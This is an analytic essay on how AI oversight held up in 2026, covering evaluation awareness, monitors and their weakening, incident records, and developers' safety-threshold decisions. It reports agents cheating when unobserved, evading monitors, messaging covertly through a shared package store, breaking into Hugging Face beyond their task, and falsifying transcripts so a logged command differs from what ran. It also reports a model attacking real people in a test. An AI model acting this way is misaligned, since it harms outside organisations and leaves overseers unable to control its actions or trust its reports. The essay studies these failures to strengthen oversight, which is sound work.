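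Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The work, which AISI summarises in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), draws on tests that AISI runs before models are released. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one such test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

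A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to detecting such a change. Anthropic had an AI investigator with access to a model's internal activity look for signs that the model regarded a situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The investigator found strong signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the influence was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

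An experiment can measure the effect directly by changing what the model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts agents to take a forbidden shortcut, and told them in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the added line | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
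| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Running only the version with the added line would have made Fable 5.2 seem far more honest than its predecessor, but the difference is much smaller without the line. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on a single task, and calls it very tentative.

Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of a larger set of trap tasks. Its average cheating rate across the whole set was about 10%, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flawed scorer in a coding task that was not designed as a trap. A model that had learned to recognise traps would probably behave this way, but one task is not enough to show that Fable 5.2 has learned to do so.

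While checking these results, peralice skimmed some runs that the grader had marked as cheating. Despite being knowledgeable, peralice at first thought the grader was mistaken, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer reading showed that the grader was right. The numbers the model claimed to use were slightly different from those in its code, and the difference mattered.

Testers can avoid some of the problem by telling a model to misbehave and checking whether a monitor notices. The fault is still planted, because the tester knows the model is trying to misbehave. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier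 models.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with safeguards switched off, and these figures exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused to attempt an escape. Undetected escapes therefore made up only about 16% of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. But the refusals offer little reassurance about how well the monitor works, since a model that had decided to escape would not refuse.

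A monitor that also reads the model's reasoning might catch more, but AISI found that this protection is weakening too. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to sustain this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave subjects out in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

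The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) disagree about whether tests with traps still provide meaningful evidence. The value of the evidence depends largely on the result, since good behaviour in a trap may only mean that the model recognised it. AISI gave three earlier Anthropic models opportunities to sabotage research and found no sabotage, but warned that a sophisticated model might act only when confident of success.

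In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people outside the exercise. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

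## How real misbehaviour by AI agents came to light

Incident records contain misbehaviour that nobody arranged, unlike the planted faults and traps used to test graders, so the records can include kinds of misbehaviour that no tester had thought of. But a case enters the records only after someone notices it and decides to report it.

To choose between automatic checks and expert readers, it helps most to know who or what first noticed the misbehaviour in each recorded case. It may have been an automated alert, a member of staff, an outsider, or someone searching old transcripts later.

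### What the records contain

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. By June 2026 it had 44 entries. METR found 18 of them in its own tests of models. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

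These totals depend heavily on who looks and who publishes. Nearly half of the catalogue comes from Anthropic's reports, while a company that published nothing could be almost absent from it, however badly its agents behaved. METR chose its own 18 cases from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, picking those that seemed most interesting in a quick review.

METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Nobody can use the catalogue to estimate how many such incidents there might be, because its entries do not come from independent searches of the same transcripts.

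None of the agents in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from their logs. METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if companies had applied it. That is encouraging, but an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation.

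OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework in September 2026, starting with six cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October. OpenAI rated two incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By then it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. By 26 September, the company had also notified over 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*).

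Published accounts often describe what an agent did but not how anyone found out. The table lists cases where the method of discovery is reasonably clear. All except METR's tests belong to one chain of events at OpenAI, which led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The details come from OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

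| What the agents did | Who or what noticed first |
|---|---|
| Cheated or overreached in METR's tests (18 cases) | METR, reviewing the runs |
| Left messages for one another and reached the internet, May 2026 | Staff on an OpenAI team |
| Scanned OpenAI's research network, late June | An automated security alert |
| Took control of a shared service, late June to early July | An automated alert, after the service failed |
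| Broke into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face |
| Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems, by 19 July | An automated security alert |
| Cheated in increasingly complex ways during earlier training | OpenAI, in a later search |
| Falsified parts of their own transcripts, July | Investigators, in a later search |

Most of the rows are stages of one episode, so counting them would be misleading. The automated alerts came while agents were still active, and each concerned a narrow sign of trouble. The later searches revealed much more about what the agents had been doing, but they came after the damage was done.

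### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of their traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. The monitor read each whole conversation, including the agent's actions and reasoning, and the more serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes.

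The monitor caught agents disguising commands to evade monitoring, calling other versions of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance in real use.

OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with what employees had reported on their own. The monitor had flagged all of those cases, and others that no employee had reported. Few other comparisons between automatic graders and people use real misbehaviour.

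One critic objected that employee reports are an easy standard for a monitor to meet. Employees who use a coding agent are busy with their own work. They are likely to notice if it deletes their files, but much less likely to notice if it reads a file it shouldn't. Conspicuous cases are also the easiest for a monitor to catch, so a monitor could catch everything employees report and still miss anything subtle.

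The critic asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against agents trying to evade it. An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitoring replied that a model would first have to think of a way to evade it, and that the monitor would probably see this planning because current models seemed unable to control their written reasoning. The researcher added that deliberately attacking the monitor was now a high priority. The reply was reasonable in March, but it depends on models continuing to write down their plans, and AISI later found that this protection was weakening.

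Another objection was that OpenAI was using its newest model to monitor its newest models. If a model began to scheme, a copy of it might deliberately leave the scheming unreported. The researcher agreed this was a concern but said that several monitors, including older models, read each run. The most common misbehaviour was also an excessive focus on completing the task, which gives a monitor no obvious reason to protect the agent.

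After a monitor flags a case, people still have to decide what it means. In one flagged case, an automatic process had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent began replying with instructions, some of them destructive, apparently meant for whatever was sending the questions. People disagreed about its motive. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate the user, while a reader of the same transcript thought the model was behaving like someone angry who wanted the questions to stop.

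The figure of 99.9% also applies only to coding agents used by staff. The largest incident that OpenAI has described took place somewhere else.

### From the first sighting to the discovery

ExploitGym is a benchmark in which agents try to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off to measure a model's full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they found one another through a shared store of software packages that all of them could reach.

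On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run left the first message in the store, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed the forbidden internet access.

A month later a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

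By the end of June, people at OpenAI had twice seen what was going on. The agents had also gained administrator rights over the store. They used it so heavily that it failed on 4 July. An alert the next day brought in responders, who found clear signs of a break-in. The responders took the store offline, removed the stolen access and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Rebuilding the store also deleted the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July.

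This kind of repair makes sense for a software flaw, but it does much less to stop agents that are trying to communicate and will look for another way. By the evening of 8 July, agents had built a new message board. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet and shared them, and the next day agents broke in.

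Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, from a security tool that had detected unusual account use on OpenAI's systems. At first nothing linked this to Hugging Face, but the following day responders found Hugging Face passwords among files that agents had saved on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those passwords during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package store in its investigation.

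The alert that led to the discovery concerned a separate break-in, about a week after the one at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which already had the evidence that pointed to OpenAI. Nobody can say how long Hugging Face would have taken to follow up that evidence.

The discovery came about eight weeks after staff first noticed the message board. Security tools had also raised alerts, but for most of that time the people who knew about the board and those who could have stopped the tests did not put the information together.

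It's easy to judge the staff who let the run continue in June too harshly, because we know which warnings turned out to matter and the staff didn't. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe and attack things, so an alert about a scan is less surprising there than it would be elsewhere. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI received that were false alarms. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signs.

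Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part, but none warned a human. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts automatically and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. One agent noted that there was no user to notify. Another reported a leaked password to the message board, apparently treating the other agents as the authority.

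Almost everything known about what OpenAI noticed, and when, comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues checked what the agents did, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its own investigation.

### Whether reading the reasoning would have helped

None of the alerts OpenAI describes came from a program or model that read the agents' reasoning. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI had such monitors on many training runs and on most of its coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

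The times fit this claim. An agent started the main message board at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, and the first successful intrusion at Hugging Face came at about 04:40 on 11 July. That left nearly 54 hours in which a monitor could have raised the alarm.

The agents also reasoned openly. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face. Agents that tried to falsify the record of their actions made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning. A monitor would have needed little skill to see that something was wrong.

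But OpenAI knew the answer before it ran the test. For its review of past runs, it improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the case it had learned from. Running the June version of the monitors on the July transcripts would better show what they could have done at the time, and testing the current system on an unrelated incident would give a better idea of what it will do next time.

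The claim also leaves out false alarms. In these tests, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents whose tasks were to attack software. The value of an early warning depends on how many other agents the monitor would have flagged, and on whether the people receiving the alerts could have picked out the serious ones.

Even a correct alert might not have been enough. In June the responders received one, understood much of what it meant and let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules for stopping a run, but the claim about July still assumes that the responders would have acted on the alert.

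Some evidence suggests that monitoring before July fell short. When OpenAI later searched a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, it found that complex cheating and serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data between agents, had increased as training went on. Either no monitor covered that run, or the monitor missed the behaviour, or nobody followed up on its flags.

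I would still expect monitors that read reasoning to have improved the odds in July, but we can't tell from OpenAI's test by how much.

### How outsiders read 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August 2026. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

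Three people could not have read all of this. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript. Reading all of them would take 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues gave most of the transcript reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, though they call these agents "often-unreliable". The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The computing would have cost about $400,000, but OpenAI provided it free.

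The three investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with parts of many transcripts. The analysis agents chose most of those parts, but the investigators picked some at random. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and checked the agents' conclusions where they could.

One of the investigators' most valuable contributions was to ask whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an agent look for whoever had written them. Of the 15 messages about Hugging Face, the agent could trace only three to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

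OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the check traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent. The sampling was mechanical and an AI agent did the searching, but people had to suspect that something was missing and keep asking for it.

The investigators also caught mistakes in the analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the agents searched for cases in which someone had considered warning a human, several of the ten they returned were false alarms.

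Errors of judgment were harder to correct. In one case, an agent used stolen access to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and described the change as routine diagnostics. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that the examples it chose made the agents look better or more impressive than they were.

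GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but are not confident that they would have noticed. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check, although it might have shared some of its habits.

They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes. This is an informed opinion that they did not test. Researchers could test it on a small scale by giving a few experts a month with 20 of the transcripts and comparing the experts' findings with the agents'.

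### When the transcript itself is false

On their third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. The agents worked on ways to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. They wrongly believed that an AI judge would read how they had solved the task, but the scorer checked only the answer, which many of the agents already had.

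In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print the word "REAL". The recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", and the agent's reasoning confirms that this was a successful trial.

An earlier automatic search for deception had missed such cases. The investigators came across some while following up its results, then added a search specifically for tampering. The new search found 96 transcripts with falsified entries, about 7% of the total. The investigators later noticed that it had missed several more, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true share is probably higher.

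All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials that were easy to recognise. A more skilful falsification might leave no evidence, but they think agents would have gone through intermediate stages before achieving one, and they saw no sign of those stages. The agents also had to prepare each falsification with steps that remained visible in the transcript.

OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This claim is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors use a different record.

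A false transcript would mislead both an AI judge and an expert, since both rely on it. Closer reading can expose only careless falsification, so the overseer also needs a second record that the agent cannot change. The copy of the message board partly served this purpose, because the investigators could compare what agents had posted with their transcripts. Some agents had tried to delete messages, but the investigators found no case where they succeeded.

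The investigation was not fully independent. OpenAI set its dates, could remove confidential information from the report, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their conclusions and say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed.

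### The UK test incident

In July 2026, during an AISI test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. AISI says that no harm resulted.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often took its targets for simulations, but that probably doesn't explain why it attacked them. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often.

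The replays make it unlikely that the attacks were simply the result of a misunderstanding. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

A replay can test an explanation in a way that reading cannot, but it requires access to the model and a scenario that someone can rebuild. Wijk and colleagues had neither for most of the Hugging Face attack, because it had developed through several days of exchanges among hundreds of agents and OpenAI had closed off access to the model behind it.

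## How developers decide that a model is safe enough to use

The leading developers publish much of their reasoning about whether a model is safe enough to release. A safety framework sets out in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. A system card reports a new model's test results, and a risk report gives the company's argument about how much danger its models pose overall. These documents are good evidence of a company's official reasons, but they can't show what its leaders said in private.

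### Why institutions adopt rules

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that institutions adopt fixed rules mainly when outsiders distrust their experts. A profession that people trust can give its opinion, but one under attack needs a procedure it can show to its opponents, even if its own members find it crude.

Porter's example of a trusted profession is British actuaries, who calculate risks for insurance companies. In 1853 a parliamentary committee wanted a standard that would let the public tell sound life insurers from unsound ones. The actuaries who testified said no formula could do this, because a company's soundness depended on details that only a skilled actuary could weigh. Parliament did not impose a formula.

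The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, was less successful at defending its discretion. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Porter's book, people early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. Congress wanted more discipline, and the Flood Control Act of 1936 required the Corps to formally compare the benefits and costs of its projects (National Academies, *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning*, 2004). Around 1940 utility companies and railroads began to attack the Corps' numbers, and it needed rules that could withstand hostile questions. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust* (Porter, 2007) describes the result as a "highly impersonal" kind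 of public reasoning.

The main objection is that such rules may not constrain anyone. Slides from the National Academies quote the view that careful cost-benefit figures have little influence on public choices, except when they legitimise positions people already hold. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a flood-control dispute in Washington state's Chehalis Basin, where cost-benefit analysis failed to end the deadlock and contributed to it. Both sources give reason to doubt that the rules restore trust or change decisions, though they don't refute Porter's account of why institutions adopt them.

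AI developers face the kind of pressure Porter describes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. But even if everyone trusted developers, they would still need automatic graders, so distrust is not their only reason to use rules.

### Thresholds written in words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines High and Critical levels of dangerous ability and sets firm consequences for each. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. Deciding whether a model has reached a level requires judgment. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee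 oversees the decision.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for hacking, a decision it announced with the words "We now believe". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools, can discover new security flaws and turn them into attacks on "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. A program can count the flaws a model finds, but someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and which of them are well protected.

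Scores can be enough to decide whether a model is safe to use when it is clearly weaker than one the company has already assessed. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. If Mythos 5 was below the threshold, Sonnet 5 almost certainly was too, so Anthropic didn't have to specify exactly where the threshold lay. A company can't use this reasoning for its strongest model, which is usually the one people worry about.

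### The biology decision for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released its strongest model in November 2026 under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic already treated its strongest models as CB-1, so the open question was whether Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2.

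Anthropic had teams work with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Both subjects were presumably safe substitutes for weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main findings from the system card.

| Finding | Whose assessment |
|---|---|
| No team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Graders marking the reports |
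| Producing the same work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5 | Graders estimating |
| The task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model, according to 13 of 16 people in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other | Participants |
| The model is highly capable at literature review and computational analysis, but a poor judge of what is new and which details matter | Anthropic, summing up |

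Only the first row is a test score in the usual sense, and even there the graders had to judge what would work. The second and third rows are opinions about how the same people would have done the task without the model. Giving the task to a second group without the model and comparing the results would be more direct.

Assuming an eight-hour working day, 15 days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16 hours that participants mentioned, which suggests that the teams saved a lot of time. But the low feasibility scores suggest that they saved it on plans that would probably have failed.

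Anthropic resolved the conflict by looking at how the model failed. It found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research with only a shallow connection to the problem and overrating small variations on existing work. These failures matter for CB-2 because a leading specialist is valuable largely for knowing which ideas are new and which details are important. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had argued similarly in September that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

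Whether a model counts as safe enough depends on the wording of the threshold as much as on the evidence. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's definition of CB-2 used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic changed it to require that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, and called this a clarification. The new threshold seems harder to meet, since a model can help a team greatly without being able to replace such specialists. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged it to be below CB-2, and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

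Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but objects that Anthropic has not said what score would have crossed it. He describes the general method as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes". He thinks this usually produces good decisions.

His larger worry is that somebody will one day find a way around the weaknesses that limit these models. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The exercise shows what particular teams achieved with the tools they had, and the teams reported significant problems with those tools. If better tools or instructions appear after the release, the same model could become much more useful to a weapon maker, and Anthropic would have no new model to assess.

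Developers can also miss slow change if they compare each model only with the previous one. If a model improves by 15% five times in a row, the last version is about twice as good as the original, though each comparison showed only a modest gain. A threshold fixed in advance would help, but developers could still miss a sudden change between tests.

### When the tests no longer separate the models

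A test that every strong model passes cannot show whether a new one is dangerous. After uncertain test results in 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give weapon makers significant help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 2025).

Anthropic later turned to other evidence when its tests could no longer rule out danger. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests of AI research ability. It relied mainly on a staff survey, in which none of the 16 respondents thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The employees knew the work well, but they were judging their own employer's product. The sample was also small. If one in ten such employees had disagreed,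 a random sample of 16 would still have included none of them about 19% of the time.

By April, Anthropic was relying on reasoned argument. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model's abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed the extra gains to advances by human researchers and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. To check this, an outsider would need to know which ideas came from people and which from models, and only Anthropic has those records.

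In AI research, staff opinion and argument replaced test scores. The change in biology was less abrupt because the Opus 4 evaluations in 2025 already included red-teaming by experts and trials with human participants. The automated biology tests have become less informative since then, so more of the decision is left to experts.

Using a numerical threshold has not ended the dispute. Anthropic defended Opus 5.5 partly by arguing that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own research. In November METR estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. Because the plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the decision depends on which estimate people believe. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was wrong to say that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

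### OpenAI's rules for stopping a run

OpenAI's changes after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 mostly concern models it is still training or testing. Whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations, OpenAI now requires monitors that read the model's reasoning. If a monitor flags an action as misaligned or dangerous, an automatic alert pages researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

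The new rule reverses the burden of proof. If OpenAI had classed the June alert about agents scanning its research network as severe, the rule would have required staff to pause the run instead of letting it continue, because the alert was true. But someone still has to decide which alerts are severe, and a scan during a hacking test might not have qualified.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also designed the monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour. A response within that time could have protected Hugging Face in July, since the agents broke in more than two days after rebuilding their message board. But they had already broken into an application on another cloud platform, Modal, the day after the rebuild, and a faster attack could be over before anyone responded.

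False alarms will affect how well the rule works. If a company gets ten severe alerts a day and responders cannot explain two of them within half an hour, it has to stop work twice a day. Its staff would be under pressure to dismiss alerts too quickly or to class fewer as severe, which would weaken the rule without changing its wording. To check for this, outsiders would need to know how many severe alerts there were, how many led to a pause, and how many dismissed alerts turned out to be true.

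In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes two of them that are purely mechanical. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job. When someone orders a research job to stop, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. This fast shutdown saves little time if people need half an hour to decide whether to give the order.

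*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as a way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough. OpenAI also wants developers to write them. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

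| Change | What the rule settles | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Required monitoring | Which runs need a monitor | Whether an action is misaligned or dangerous |
| 30-minute limit | What to do when responders are unsure | Which alerts are severe, and which are false |
| Automatic stop on internet access | The whole immediate response | Whether it is safe to restart |
| Safety documents | That someone must write down the argument | Whether the argument is good enough |

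Automatic stops leave the least to judgment and suit conditions a program can detect. OpenAI's long-term aim is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would extend this approach to conduct that is much harder to define. Safety cases require more judgment because someone has to weigh a long argument about things nobody has measured directly.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, divides its assessment of misaligned models into eight numbered claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment in all situations is "very unlikely", and another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Critics can therefore challenge a particular claim instead of the overall conclusion. But no one can calculate with these phrases, and some of the evidence comes from how models behave in tests, which they may recognise as tests more often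 than Anthropic believes.

### Who can check the decision

Written rules help outsiders hold a company to account. After the Hugging Face attack, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have entered a risk category in which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. The experts could say this without access to the models because OpenAI had published the policy. But they could not determine whether the models had entered the category, because that required more evidence and OpenAI's judgment.

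In August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. Most of the text dated from December 2023, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Updating an outdated rule is sensible, but a company that can rewrite its own threshold can also loosen it so that a new model passes. Outsiders can guard against this by applying the old and new versions to the same model and asking the company to explain any difference in the results.

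People making a judgment such as the CB-2 decision can consider things no rule anticipated, including the odd ways Mythos 5.2 overrated its own ideas. To audit that decision, an outsider would need the teams' reports, each grader's marks and a second group of experts to mark the same reports independently. Some of that material could help a weapon maker, so Anthropic has a good reason not to publish it, but the company could still show the material to vetted outside specialists.

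Anthropic already allows limited outside assessment of its models' ability to do AI research. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In both cases, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this and has since published a separate assessment with much more internal information.

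METR wants independent researchers to be able to investigate serious incidents by running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This would let them test the company's explanation instead of only reading it. OpenAI has backed two California bills that could make outside checks more routine, one on independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

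Developers could make their judgments easier to check without turning them into formulas. Before testing a model, Anthropic could publish which test results would lead it to declare that the model had crossed CB-2, which would answer Mowshowitz's complaint. If the results reached that level and Anthropic's experts still thought the model had not crossed CB-2, they could overrule the threshold but would have to explain why in public. War-game umpires who may overrule a rulebook leave a similar record.

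Britain eventually took a similar approach to its insurers. In 1853, actuaries persuaded Parliament to trust their discretion, although many worked for the companies they were assessing. In 1869 a large life insurer, the Albert, collapsed. The law Parliament passed the next year still let actuaries choose how to value a company's obligations, but it required insurers to publish their accounts and the basis of the valuation so that other actuaries could check the work.
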